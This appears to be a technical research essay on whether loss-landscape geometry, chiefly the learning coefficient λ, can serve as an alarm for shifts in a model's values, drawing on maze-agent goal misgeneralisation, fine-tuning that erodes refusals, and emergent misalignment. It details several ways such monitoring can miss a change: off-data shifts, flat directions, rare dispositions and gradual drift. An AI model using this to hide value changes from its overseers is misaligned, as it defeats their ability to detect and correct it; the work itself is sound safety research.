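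| Phase | Policy | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.42 | 5.65 |
| 2 | Go to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on a shortest path | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| 3 | Go to the cheese by a shortest path | 328.69 | 85.21 |

The second policy, "go to the corner", is an example of goal misgeneralisation. The model learns a goal that fits its training data but differs from the intended one, and then competently pursues it in situations where the two goals call for different behaviour. If α = 0, the cheese is in the corner in every training level, and the fully trained mouse heads for the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. With α = 0.6, the mouse also learns the corner policy during training but eventually stops following it. The researchers note that stopping one of their runs at checkpoint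 2,000 would have produced a corner-seeking mouse.

The two goals often lead to different behaviour when the cheese can be anywhere. There are 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese in different cells. The corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese only if it doesn't have to move down or right to get there, which is true of 4,235 placements, or 29%. But if the cheese is in the corner, both policies take a shortest path to it and have zero regret, so regret can't distinguish them.

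One could object that the corner-seeking mouse wants cheese but hasn't yet learned to move down or right. This is consistent with its habit of passing through the cheese when it can. The change from phase 2 to phase 3 would then be partly a gain in skill, and so an imperfect stand-in for a change in values.

The free energy formula, with regret in place of the loss, gives a rough estimate of how long the wrong goal might last. It favors the corner-seeking policy until n/log n exceeds the gap in λ divided by the gap in regret, where n is the number of episodes. Between phases 2 and 3, the gap in mean λ is about 203, and the gap in regret is about 0.62α if the mouse always has time to reach the cheese. With α = 0.6, the formula would favor the cheese-seeking policy after about 4,600 episodes. With α = 0.001 the switch would take about 5 million episodes, and with α = 0 it would never happen.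 These figures aren't forecasts, since ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, but they show how much the timing of the switch can depend on a few unusual levels.

In the 25 runs, λ rose rapidly at each transition, as an alarm would need it to, but regret fell at the same moments, so a developer could have spotted the transitions without estimating λ. The researchers tested whether λ is just regret in different units. If it were, λ would rise by the same amount per unit of regret lost at both transitions. In the 23 runs with all three phases, the two rates differed (p ≈ 0.0001). This shows that λ contains some information that regret doesn't, but not that λ would change if regret stayed constant.

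The table also shows how much λ varies within a phase. If the estimates follow bell curves, a cutoff at λ = 200 would misclassify about 6% of phase 2 estimates and a similar share of phase 3 estimates. Comparing checkpoints from the same run could avoid some of this error.

### Measuring on corner levels alone

To test whether the measurement misses a change, λ has to be estimated on levels where both policies do equally well. The researchers did this by taking networks trained with α = 0.6 and estimating λ with α = 0, so that the cheese was always in the corner. Only 120 of the 14,520 placements meet this condition, and a mouse that switches from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese has zero regret on them before and after the switch.

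According to the abstract of the paper's January 2026 version, λ detected the transitions even on a part of the environment where the policies had the same regret. The November 2026 version doesn't repeat this in its abstract or main text, but an appendix still includes the experiment, with curves for all 25 runs. There the researchers report that the transition from phase 2 to phase 3 is "frequently visible", either as a spike in the estimate or as a sudden change in its slope. They also report that the estimates vary much more, within and between runs, than those made on the training distribution, and suggest that better sampler settings might reduce this variation.

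The appendix doesn't give the mean λ for each phase on corner levels, or the number of runs in which the transition was visible. An earlier version has similar plots for 25 networks, most trained with α = 0.68. These give a rough idea of how much runs vary, since one run's curve fits on a scale marked up to 75, while others are on scales marked up to 750.

Values of λ measured on these levels can't be compared directly with those in the table. The main text justifies measuring on a different mix of levels from the one used in training, but only when α is strictly between 0 and 1, because the same policies are then optimal for every mix. At α = 0 the corner-seeking policy becomes optimal too. λ is still defined for both policies, since both minimize the regret, but the set of minima is larger.

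The experiment is evidence that a change in behaviour on unsampled inputs doesn't always leave the measurement exactly the same. The mouse's behaviour changed on levels outside the measurement, and the estimates on the measured levels often changed at the same time. We'd expect this if the new policy used some of the same weights as the old one. Such changes may be especially easy to detect in a convolutional network, because it applies the same weights at every position in the image.

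But "frequently" doesn't give a detection rate, and, as with the transformer stages, the researchers were looking back at changes they already knew about. Someone using these spikes as an alarm would also need to know how often similar ones occur when the policy isn't changing, which could be often because the estimates vary so much. A brief spike is also easier to miss than a lasting rise, since it affects only the checkpoints close to it.

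Equal regret also doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. All 184,756 shortest paths from the bottom-right cell to the top-left corner earn the same reward, and the mouse might start to prefer different ones when it switches to seeking the cheese. In that case, some measured outputs would have changed, and λ could have moved for that reason. Comparing the mouse's move probabilities on corner levels before and after the transition would help show whether this happened.

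### Old and new cases inside the network

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied how the same kind of mouse handles different starting positions. They estimated a refined LLC for each part of the network by letting only that part's weights vary. They then estimated susceptibilities, which here measure how much a part's refined LLC would rise or fall if one starting position became slightly more common.

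Early in phase 3, the positions formed two clusters, those that the corner-seeking policy could already handle and those where it had failed. Making the first kind more common tended to lower the refined LLCs, while making the second more common tended to raise them. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simple routine for the first kind and added a more complex one for the second.

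In a corner level, the mouse never has to move down or right, so every corner level is an old case. Measuring only on corner levels leaves out the positions that seem to depend most on the new routine. Susceptibilities suggest that such a measurement would understate the change, but we can't use them to estimate by how much, because they describe small shifts in the data and removing every new case is a very large one.

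Elliott and colleagues also describe an extreme version of this arrangement, in which a network uses one set of weights for one class of inputs and a separate set for another. If the measurement data contained only the first class, the measurement would completely miss any change to the second set of weights. They expect their own network to be less neatly divided, with certain weights mattering much more for some inputs than for others.

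During phase 3 the two clusters began to merge, and the spread of the susceptibilities shrank by a factor of about 7 on average across ten runs. λ also fell, while the policy stayed almost the same. The training distribution includes every possible placement, so behaviour hardly changed anywhere, even though the geometry did. An alarm could flag this change even though the mouse's goal had not changed.

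Another experiment by Elliott and colleagues shows that a few inputs can influence which goal a model ends up with. In phase 1, while the mouse still ignored the cheese, about 20 of the 14,520 placements stood out in the susceptibilities. In these, the cheese is next to the top-left corner and the mouse starts along one of the two walls that meet there. When they removed these placements from training, 67 of 100 runs reached phase 3, compared with 89 of 100 when they removed a comparison set instead and 96 of 105 when they removed nothing. The geometry in phase 1 thus contained evidence about a later change of goal, but they could find it only because they had estimated susceptibilities for every placement.

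## Changes along directions the loss ignores

A network's weights can move a long way without changing its loss. The effect on the model's values depends on what happens to its outputs.

Some changes to a model's weights, called re-parameterisations, leave its output the same on every possible input. For example, you can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. Such changes can't alter the model's values, so an alarm for value changes should ignore them.

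An off-data change alters a model's outputs on other inputs but leaves its outputs on the measurement data the same. This happened when the scoring model's values shifted against bystanders.

Training can also leave the average loss unchanged by improving the model's outputs on some examples in the measurement data and worsening them on others. Suppose the data include two requests that the model should refuse. It refuses request A with probability 0.8 and request B with probability 0.4, so its average loss on the two is 0.57. If training swapped these probabilities, the average would still be 0.57, but the model would comply with request A three times as often. A developer could find this change by looking at the loss on each example separately, but that wouldn't reveal a change that only affects the model's outputs on inputs outside the data.

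Trade-offs are possible only while a model falls short of the best possible loss, because a model at that loss gives every response its true probability, which fixes all of its outputs on the measurement data. Language models don't reach that loss, so trade-offs remain possible for them.

### A valley with a hidden output

The bystander example moved the model along a straight valley. Valleys can also curve, and then different geometric measures may disagree. Suppose a network with weights a and c outputs a·c on the measured inputs and c on all others. If the right answer on the measured inputs is 1, the loss is

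L = (ac − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever c = 1/a, so the minima form a curve. The model could move along this curve from a = c = 1 to a = 0.1 and c = 10.

| | a = 1, c = 1 | a = 0.1, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output on measured inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Output on other inputs | 1 | 10 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 4 | 200.02 |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. On the valley floor the two eigenvalues are 0 and 2(a² + c²), which gives the numbers in the table. The valley has become much narrower.

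λ stays at 1/2 because dividing a by 10 and multiplying c by 10 doesn't change their product, so this rescaling maps the surroundings of one point exactly onto the surroundings of the other. As *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* notes, λ is the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Curvature isn't, because it depends on distances, and the rescaling stretches them.

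A developer who tracked the Hessian as well as λ would therefore see a fifty-fold rise in curvature, but the rise wouldn't show that anything important had happened. A network that outputs a·c on every input has the same loss, (ac − 1)², and the same move raises its curvature just as much without changing any of its outputs. Since the measured loss is the same function of the weights in both networks, no measure of its geometry can distinguish the network whose outputs stay the same from the one in which an output is multiplied by ten.

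The estimate of λ may also change when λ doesn't. With the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used on Pythia (γ = 300 and nβ = 30), the estimate would be about 0.14 at the first point and 0.48 at the second. The pull towards the checkpoint is strong compared with the curvature at a = c = 1, so the walk spreads less than the loss alone would allow. This change in the estimate might set off an alarm, but the harmless network would set it off too.

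### Moving to another branch

λ does react when the model moves to a part of the low-loss region with a different shape. Suppose a network outputs a·b²·x, the right answer is 0, and x² averages 1. The loss is then

L = a²b⁴

which is zero if either weight is zero. The minima form two straight branches that cross at the origin. On the branch a = 0, away from the crossing, b⁴ is nearly constant and the loss grows as a², so λ = 1/2. On the branch b = 0, the loss grows as b⁴, so λ = 1/4. At the crossing itself λ is also 1/4.

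*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) explains that where branches cross, as in a²b⁴, the smallest of the weights' contributions determines the result, rather than their sum.

Suppose b is also the network's output on some unmeasured inputs. On the branch a = 0, b can grow from 1 to 10 while λ stays at 1/2. If b instead shrinks to 0 and the model then moves along the other branch, λ falls to 1/4 and stays there, whereas in the earlier model it dipped only briefly as concern for bystanders passed through zero.

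However, the size of the fall in λ doesn't indicate how much the behaviour changes. Moving b from 0.01 to 0 halves λ but changes the unmeasured output by only 0.01, while moving b from 1 to 10 changes that output by 9 and leaves λ the same. An estimate of λ would also make the difference less clear near the crossing, because at b = 0.01 the loss is a² divided by 100 million, which the sampler would have trouble distinguishing from zero.

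### Weight decay

On a level valley floor, the gradient of the loss is zero, so something else has to move the model. The best-understood cause of this movement is weight decay.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describes a model with two weights that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 give zero loss. Starting from (−1, 1), the model gets close to (0, 2) in about ten steps. Weight decay then moves it along the zero-loss line for a few hundred more steps until it reaches roughly (1, 1), the point on that line with the smallest sum of squared weights.

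When the weights (w₁, w₂) are (0, 2), the model outputs 10 for 3 + 5, because it doubles the second number and ignores the first. When they reach (1, 1), it outputs 8, and it has learned to add while its training loss stayed close to zero. The training loss, (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², has the same slope, curvature and λ everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, so an alarm that measured geometry on the training example would miss the change.

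Weight decay improved the model here only because the correct rule happened to have the smallest weights. If the intended rule had been to double the second number, the model would have learned it within ten steps and then lost it. The supply-ordering model could lose its check for approved suppliers in the same way, if the training data never require the check and the check's weights serve no other purpose.

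Musat proves that this behaviour is general when weight decay is very weak and training steps are very small. Once a network has memorised its training data, it stays close to the zero-loss set and moves along it in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) extends the analysis to several optimisers (the rules that turn slopes into weight updates), including AdamW, a common choice for language models.

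Another of Musat's theorems is directly relevant to λ. If a smooth network has at least as many weights as training outputs, its zero-loss set has no crossings for almost every dataset. The example a²b⁴ is an exception because its right answer is exactly 0. If the right answer were 1, the minima would satisfy ab² = 1 and form smooth curves that never meet.

Without crossings, each training output contributes exactly 1/2 to λ everywhere on the zero-loss set. A network that had memorised 1,000 numbers would have λ = 500 on those examples, however far its weights drifted and however much its outputs on other examples changed. This is a good reason not to measure geometry only on examples a model has memorised. On a larger sample that includes examples the model still gets wrong, both the loss and λ could change as the weights drift.

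Along the curved valley, however, a² + c² is smallest at a = c = 1, so weight decay would bring the model back from c = 10 rather than cause the change.

### Noise and simpler representations

Another possible cause is gradient noise. Each training step uses only a small batch of examples, so its direction is partly random. Over time, the random parts can add up to a steady drift instead of canceling out.

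*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) proved this for training with random errors in the labels. Even at a solution with no training error, the weights move along the zero-error set unless a certain penalty is already level there. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) describes the effect as a gradual fall in the loss's sharpness, measured by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A noticeable fall takes on the order of η^(−1.6) steps at learning rate η, which is about 63,000 steps at η = 0.001, up to a constant factor.

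In the curved valley the sharpness is 2(a² + c²), so label noise would also bring the model back to a = c = 1. More generally, a drift that lowers sharpness should show up in the Hessian even if λ doesn't change. Tracking both λ and the Hessian would be useful, although the Hessian still wouldn't show whether the drift affected any outputs.

Noise can also make the weights wander with no preferred direction. *Learning the identity* (2026) discusses an earlier model in which this happens. The minima in that model differ only by a rotation of the network's internal signals, so the wandering just re-parameterises the network and does no harm.

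Several theories predict that noise favours simpler internal representations. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) treats gradient noise as an extra penalty, with strength equal to the learning rate divided by the batch size, that can favour symmetric solutions, such as ones where two neurons do the same thing. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, argue that the same kind of force pushes different networks towards similar representations. If two neurons differed only in how they responded to unmeasured inputs, merging them could erase a distinction that mattered for the model's values, though neither paper tests for this.

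A direction can also look flat when it slopes slightly. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes long channels where the loss falls extremely slowly. Along them, the outgoing weights of two neurons grow towards plus and minus infinity while their incoming weights become equal. Common training methods often end up in these channels, which are easily mistaken for ordinary flat minima.

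A large movement along such a channel may still have little effect on behaviour. Suppose the pair of neurons outputs A·(s(x + 1/A) − s(x)), where s is the function each neuron applies to its input. As A grows, this output approaches the slope of s at x. Increasing A from 10 to 1,000 therefore changes the output only slightly, even though it makes the outgoing weights a hundred times larger. So the distance a model has moved is no better a guide to its values than λ is.

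### Would drift produce a coherent goal?

One objection is that this drift could do little to a model's values, because a coherent goal requires many weights to work together and few of the possible paths through weight space lead to any particular goal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states a version of this objection as a theorem before arguing against it. Suppose that a model's safe behaviour depends on d special directions out of n. A random step then has, on average, only a fraction d/n of its squared length in those directions. With a billion weights and 1,000 special directions, it would take about a million random steps to move the model as far in those directions as one step aimed along them.

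The objection is convincing for purely random drift. It is more convincing about gaining a goal than about losing a safeguard, because breaking something usually takes less precision than building it. But weight decay and training on new data aren't random. In the curved valley example, suppose developers start training the model on the unmeasured inputs and reward an output of 10. Training will then increase c to 10 and reduce a to 0.1, which keeps the measured answers right.

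Springer and colleagues study fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They cite earlier experiments in which fewer than 100 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made language models much more likely to answer harmful requests. Their explanation is that the training path can curve towards the special directions even if it starts at right angles to them.

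As a toy example, let x be a weight that the new task uses and s a weight that safe behaviour depends on, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x + x·s. At the start, the loss slopes only along x, so the first small step does not change s. But the slope along s equals x, so s starts to move once x has moved. After a short training time t, x is about t and s is about −t²/2. If we measure the damage to safety as s², the damage is about t⁴/4, so training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage. Springer and colleagues prove that under similar conditions, the damage in a real network grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in fine-tuning.

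Their experiments support only part of this account. They fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets, some of them harmless, and every resulting model gave more harmful answers than the original. When fine-tuning could change all of the weights, the more damaging datasets mostly moved the model further in the directions that mattered for safe answers. This pattern disappeared with a method that restricts the changes and needs less computation. They didn't measure how much the path curved because that would have taken too much computation, so the t⁴ law is still a theoretical result. But the experiments do give good reason to reject random movement as a model of fine-tuning.

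Measurements of geometry may detect these changes if the measurement data include safety-related requests. In Springer and colleagues' theory, the loss on such requests is especially sharp in the special directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning concentrates this sharpness in certain late layers and disrupts the step there that turns the model's recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Developers who measured geometry only on the harmless fine-tuning data could miss this disruption.

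### A character the model already contains

A model can also acquire a new goal more easily if it already contains most of the machinery for it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied how fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf compared the internal signals of a 14-billion-weight model without this fine-tuning when instructions described the speaker as reckless and when they described the speaker as cautious. The differences lay along much the same small set of directions for four unrelated subjects.

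When Nadaf blocked these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions made almost no difference. Adding the main direction to the original model's signals, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the blocking may have removed a more general ability to play a character. Even so, the results suggest that a small shift along the right direction can produce a coherent change in behaviour without the model having to build a new character.

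Nadaf also tested whether the loss is insensitive to such a push. If it were, the loss would grow more slowly than quadratically for small steps along the misalignment directions in weight space. The measured exponent was 2.001 along those directions and 2.002 along random ones, so growth was close to quadratic in both. The test could have detected a degenerate direction, since it returned 4.00 for fourth-power growth that Nadaf had planted. Total curvature was also about seven times as high along the misalignment directions as along random ones.

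Nadaf's result is direct evidence against the idea that harmful changes mostly follow degenerate directions, but it comes from one model. Nadaf chose the weight directions based on how misalignment training had moved the model, and didn't check whether the loss is equally steep along directions from harmless fine-tuning. The loss in this test also measured particular behaviours, so the loss on ordinary web text might respond less.

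### Nearly the same loss, different answers

Trade-offs among measured outputs are common in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) copied a model partway through training, made a small random change to one copy, and then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order. The change was typically about one part in 100,000 and affected either the weights or one of the two running averages of past slopes that the optimiser keeps. The study includes 364 such pairs.

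Liu and colleagues changed the weights of a model with 76.8 million weights at step 2,000 of its 5,000 training steps. After 200 more steps, the changed and unchanged copies differed on the most likely next word 35.7% of the time. They gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions, and only 0.8% of the passages they generated were identical. In one set of 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers differed, but both copies scored 56.0%.

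The effect depended heavily on the model and on when the change was made. The table compares copies after 1,000 further steps, including copies of OLMo-1B, an openly available model with about 1.5 billion weights.

| | Small model, changed at step 2,000 | Small model, changed at step 4,000 | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next word differs | about 27% | 1–1.5% | 2.3% |
| Generated passages identical | 0% | 75% | 63.6% |
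| Benchmark answers unchanged | 87% | 99% | about 99% |
| Difference in loss | at most 0.06 | at most 0.06 | 0.0002 |

Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to near-ties. If a model gives two words probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny shift can change which word is more likely while changing the loss on that word by only about 0.004. When the model writes a passage, one different word changes the context for every later word, so the two copies' passages soon diverge. Many of these flips wouldn't count as value-relevant changes, because the probabilities hardly move. But the probabilities did move in the small model, where the average difference in predictions between copies changed at step 2,000 was about 240 times that in OLMo-1B, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

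Liu and colleagues also devised a score to predict which checkpoints would be sensitive. But across ten checkpoints of the small model, the learning rate correlated more strongly with how far the updates diverged (0.98) than the score did (0.64). Sensitivity may therefore largely reflect the size of the training steps. Gentler training at the sensitive stages reduced the disagreement from 35.7% to 0.83% but raised the loss by 0.11.

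An alarm that tracks an average can miss many changes in individual outputs if the average stays stable. The study doesn't show that values change in this way. Its benchmarks test common sense and elementary science, and it compares two copies at the same stage of training rather than two checkpoints from one run. It also doesn't establish whether λ would differ between the copies.

### Measuring one direction at a time

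λ combines the contributions of all directions into one number, so changes in different directions can cancel. If the loss changes from a² + b⁴ to a⁴ + b², for example, λ is 3/4 both times. Shirodkar's method could detect this change because it measures dead directions, in which the model's predictions stop responding to small changes in the weights, one at a time at a single checkpoint.

The method first uses a detector to choose a direction, usually one in which a layer's signals hardly vary. It then moves the weights a distance t in that direction and measures how strongly the predictions respond to a further small step. If the loss grows as t^(2k), this response grows as t^(2(k−1)), so measuring it at several distances reveals k. The direction contributes 1/(2k) to λ. For a², the response is constant, so k = 1 and the contribution is 1/2. For b⁴, the response grows as the square of the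 distance, so k = 2 and the contribution is 1/4. The method doesn't use the random walk that makes estimates of λ noisy.

Shirodkar tested the method in cases where theory predicts k. In networks that only multiply by matrices, k should equal the number of layers, and the method returned 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07 for three, four and five layers. It also returned the predicted values for dead neurons in an image-recognition transformer that Shirodkar trained from scratch.

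The method also tries to separate these genuine degeneracies from the harmless symmetries of the architecture. Along a symmetry, the response should stay close to zero. An image model that others had trained and Shirodkar had fine-tuned had no dead neurons, and all the dead directions the method identified were symmetries. However, some symmetries follow curved paths. If the method moves in a straight line along one, the response grows as it would for k = 2, and only its tiny size shows that the direction is a symmetry.

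But a response close to zero doesn't prove that a direction is harmless, because the method computes the response on a particular set of data. Shirodkar mentions models that send each input to only a few of their subnetworks. A subnetwork can look inactive on one collection of text because none of that text reaches it, but be active on another. Training could change the model's values in that subnetwork while the method reported a flat direction. For any flat direction that isn't a known symmetry, a developer would have to move the weights along it and check the outputs on different data.

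The method also depends on its detector, since a direction chosen at random will almost always look ordinary. There are dead directions to measure only after a network has begun to compress what it has learned, leaving some neurons unused. According to Shirodkar, standard language-model pretraining is mostly still in the phase before this compression, so the method would report no dead directions at most checkpoints.

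## Changes too faint or too gradual to register

Measurements sometimes miss a change in a model's values even when it occurs on inputs in the measurement data and along a direction that affects the loss. The change may be smaller than the noise in the estimate, or too gradual to show up between neighbouring checkpoints. Better measurement can help in these cases because there is a signal to detect, but the amount of measurement needed may be impractical.

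### How large is the signal?

The estimate of λ is nβ times the average excess loss at the sampled weights. Suppose a disposition changes on a share p of the measured examples, and the average excess loss on those examples changes by d. If nothing changes on the other examples, the average over all the data changes by p·d, and the estimate moves by about

nβ · p · d

For illustration, let nβ = 1,000 and d = 1, and let the difference between two estimates have a standard deviation of 5.

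| Share of examples affected (p) | Change in the estimate | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The change has to affect about 1% of the measured examples to stand out by two standard deviations. If it affected one example in 100,000, the developers would need a million times as many independent estimates to detect it equally clearly.

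Setting d = 1 is generous. If the estimate is 100 at nβ = 1,000, the average excess loss over all the data is 0.1, so d = 1 assumes that the excess loss on the affected examples changes by ten times that average. With d = 0.1, the change would have to affect 10% of the examples.

A larger nβ multiplies the noise as well as p·d. In the example, a standard deviation of 5 in the estimate corresponds to an error of 0.005 in the average loss, and p·d has to be twice that to register. A larger nβ also keeps the walk closer to the checkpoint, which usually makes d smaller, so it helps only if the error in the average loss shrinks faster than d does.

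Many dispositions that matter for safety probably concern a small share of ordinary text. If one web page in 100,000 resembles a request for help with a crime, a model that stops refusing such requests is in the bottom row of the table. The misalignment directions that Nadaf found to be steep would look 100,000 times less steep if the tested behaviours made up one example in 100,000 and the loss on the other examples didn't change along those directions.

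A change can be easier to detect than the formula predicts from its share of the data, because the formula assumes that the change has no effect on the other examples. This assumption can fail when the same weights serve several functions. In one case, concern for bystanders made a neuron's effect on unrelated scores more fragile.

### A weight that matters on few examples

A rare disposition can also have a large effect on λ itself and almost none on the estimate. Suppose the loss near one checkpoint is a². By a later checkpoint, the model has begun to use another weight, b, on a share p of the measured examples, so that the loss is

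L = a² + p·b²

The true λ rises from 1/2 to 1 however small p is, because λ describes the limit as the permitted excess loss goes to zero, and any squared term counts in that limit. The walk used to estimate λ doesn't reach that limit, so if p is tiny, the pull back towards the checkpoint restrains b far more than the loss does. The estimated contribution of b is nβ·p / (2nβ·p + γ), where γ is the localisation strength.

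| p | True contribution of b | Estimate with nβ = 1,000, γ = 1 | Estimate with nβ = 30, γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.00001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.000001 |

The last column uses the settings that Urdshals and colleagues chose for Pythia. With those settings, b contributes much less than 0.5 even if the model uses it on every example, unless the loss curves more steeply than b² does.

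The estimate includes half of b's true contribution when p = γ/(2nβ), which is 0.0005 for the third column. For weights that matter more rarely than this, the included share falls toward zero. Running the walk longer would not help, because it would only give a more precise value for a number that barely depends on b.

A disposition that uses many weights would produce a larger signal. If a thousand weights like b came into use at p = 0.00001, the true λ would rise by 500, and the estimate with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1 would rise by nearly 10. A change that builds new machinery might therefore be detectable even if the model rarely uses it, but a change that redirects existing machinery probably wouldn't be.

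### Strong and weak patterns in text

Counting examples is a crude way to measure rarity in language, because one pattern can appear in thousands of different sentences. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, divide text into patterns that they call modes. They use a table with a column for every possible context and a row for every possible continuation, where each cell holds the probability of that continuation given that context. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, here with more weight on common contexts. Each pattern links a set of contexts to a set of continuations, and its singular value measures its strength.

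For example, suppose "Aires" appears after every "Buenos" and nowhere else. This pair is a mode, and its singular value is the square root of the probability of "Buenos". If one word in 10,000 is "Buenos", the singular value is 0.01. A similar pair that is 10,000 times rarer has a singular value of 0.0001.

If several contexts all lead to the same continuation, and no other context does, they form a single mode whose singular value is the square root of their combined probability. A stock refusal given to a thousand different requests could therefore be a much stronger pattern than if it were given to only one of them.

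Modes in real text are less tidy but often recognisable. In the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, Chen and Murfet found a mode that links phrases such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the word "to", and another that links various openings to a closing bracket.

They then simplify the data by removing all modes weaker than some cutoff and taking the closest valid probability distribution that uses only the remaining modes. Their main theorem compares estimates of λ from the real data and the simplified data, at the same checkpoint and with the same random noise in both walks. Under certain conditions the estimates are almost equal, so the weak modes barely affect the measurement.

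The most important conditions concern the region of weights that the walk visits:

- Removing the weak modes changes the slope of the loss by less than a small amount A. The idea is that the model can't easily learn these patterns from where it is.
- Removing them changes the loss itself by less than a small amount B.
- The slope doesn't change too quickly from place to place. If M is the most it can change per unit of distance, then M must be less than γ/(nβ).

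If the step size is constant, and Q is a limit on how steep the loss is, the two estimates differ by at most about

nβ·Q·A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B

For recent experiments on the largest Pythia model discussed earlier, Chen and Murfet give nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so M has to be below 30. They consider Q = 10 reasonable. With that value and M = 20, the theorem's limit becomes 10A + 20B. If the weak modes matter on one example in 100,000, and removing them changes the loss and the slope on that example by at most 10 each, then A and B are both 0.0001, and the two estimates can differ by only about 0.003.

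It isn't clear that real language models meet these conditions. Chen and Murfet couldn't find curvature measurements for large transformers. The figure they found, for an image-recognition network with 270,000 weights, was about 150, five times the limit. They suggest that halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which is close to that figure. They leave better bounds on A and B for modern transformers to future work, and their proof may need larger batches than people use in practice. The theorem explains how weak patterns can drop out of an estimate, but it doesn't provide a cutoff for any particular model.

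Chen and Murfet justify the first condition mainly by considering patterns that a model hasn't learned and is unlikely to learn soon. That justification doesn't apply to a disposition the model has just acquired. The slope could still be small because the disposition affects so few examples, as in the calculation above, but a strong effect on a rare pattern might violate the condition.

The theorem may help explain why estimates are stable at checkpoints that aren't minima of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues had suggested that the estimate might describe a different surface. Chen and Murfet propose that this surface is the loss on the patterns the model has already learned, since training is more likely to have reached a minimum of that loss than of the full one. They don't claim to have settled the question, but if they are right, an alarm based on λ mostly tracks the geometry of the stronger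 patterns in the measurement data.

### Inverse temperature as a resolution setting

The inverse temperature β determines how weak a pattern can be before it goes undetected. Both terms of Chen and Murfet's limit on the difference between the two estimates grow with β, so keeping the estimates equally close at a higher β requires a smaller A and B. This means lowering the cutoff so that the simplified data keep more of the weak modes. Chen and Murfet compare β to a control for the resolution at which people examine the landscape.

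In the example with the weight b, multiplying nβ by ten divides the halfway point p = γ/(2nβ) by ten, so the measurement can detect uses of b that are ten times rarer. For word pairs like "Buenos Aires", the singular value is the square root of the pair's probability, so the same change makes modes about three times weaker detectable.

This suggests measuring λ at several values of β instead of one. A change that appeared only at the higher values would probably involve a rare pattern or a shallow direction in the landscape. Chen and Murfet note that researchers had not yet thoroughly studied how β affects estimates for transformers, beyond finding settings that work. These settings tend to be far below the value the theory recommends, and raising nβ far enough to include examples as rare as one in 100,000 might make the walk unstable. It may be easier to use measurement data in which the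 relevant examples are more common.

### A steady slope has no boundary

Unlike a faint change, a gradual one may leave plenty of evidence in the estimates that the alarm's rule doesn't use. One example is Hoogland and colleagues' rule for finding stages, which marks a boundary wherever λ levels off on a logarithmic time scale.

In each of two invented training runs, λ rises from 20 at step 1,000 to 60 at step 100,000. In the first run, λ rises to 40, stays there from step 5,000 to step 20,000, and then rises to 60. The rule finds the level stretch and divides the run into two stages. In the second run, λ rises by 20 for every tenfold increase in training time. The curve is never close to level, so the rule treats the whole run as a single stage.

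If the second model's values changed around step 10,000, the list of stages would not flag that step. The rule is meant to divide a run at its pauses, so it cannot divide a run that has none. This makes it unsuitable as an alarm, which has to respond to movement.

A rule that flags large differences between neighbouring checkpoints responds to movement, but it also has trouble with this run. If the developers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, λ rises by 6 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 but by only 0.09 between steps 100,000 and 101,000. A change that is steady on the logarithmic scale therefore becomes harder to detect this way as training goes on.

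### Distance from a trusted checkpoint

Developers could instead test one checkpoint thoroughly and compare every later checkpoint with it. In the earlier example, λ rose by 1 per checkpoint, from 100 to 140. Single estimates had a standard deviation of 4, and the rule flagged differences above 17. The difference from the first checkpoint would typically cross that threshold after about 17 checkpoints. Averaging 16 estimates at the first checkpoint would reduce the noise in each comparison, so developers could lower the threshold to about 12 without causing more false alarms from noise.

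Adding up the sizes of all the small differences along the way would not reveal the rise, because the noise adds up as well. Differences between neighbouring estimates would average about 4.5 in size even if λ never moved, so 40 of them would add up to about 180. With the steady rise of 1 per checkpoint, the expected total is about 183, so the overall rise of 40 would add only about 3.

Fitting a straight line through the estimates works much better. With 41 estimates and the same noise, the fitted slope would be 1, give or take about 0.05, so a gradual change of this size can be detected despite the noise. It is harder to tell whether the movement in the estimates has anything to do with values.

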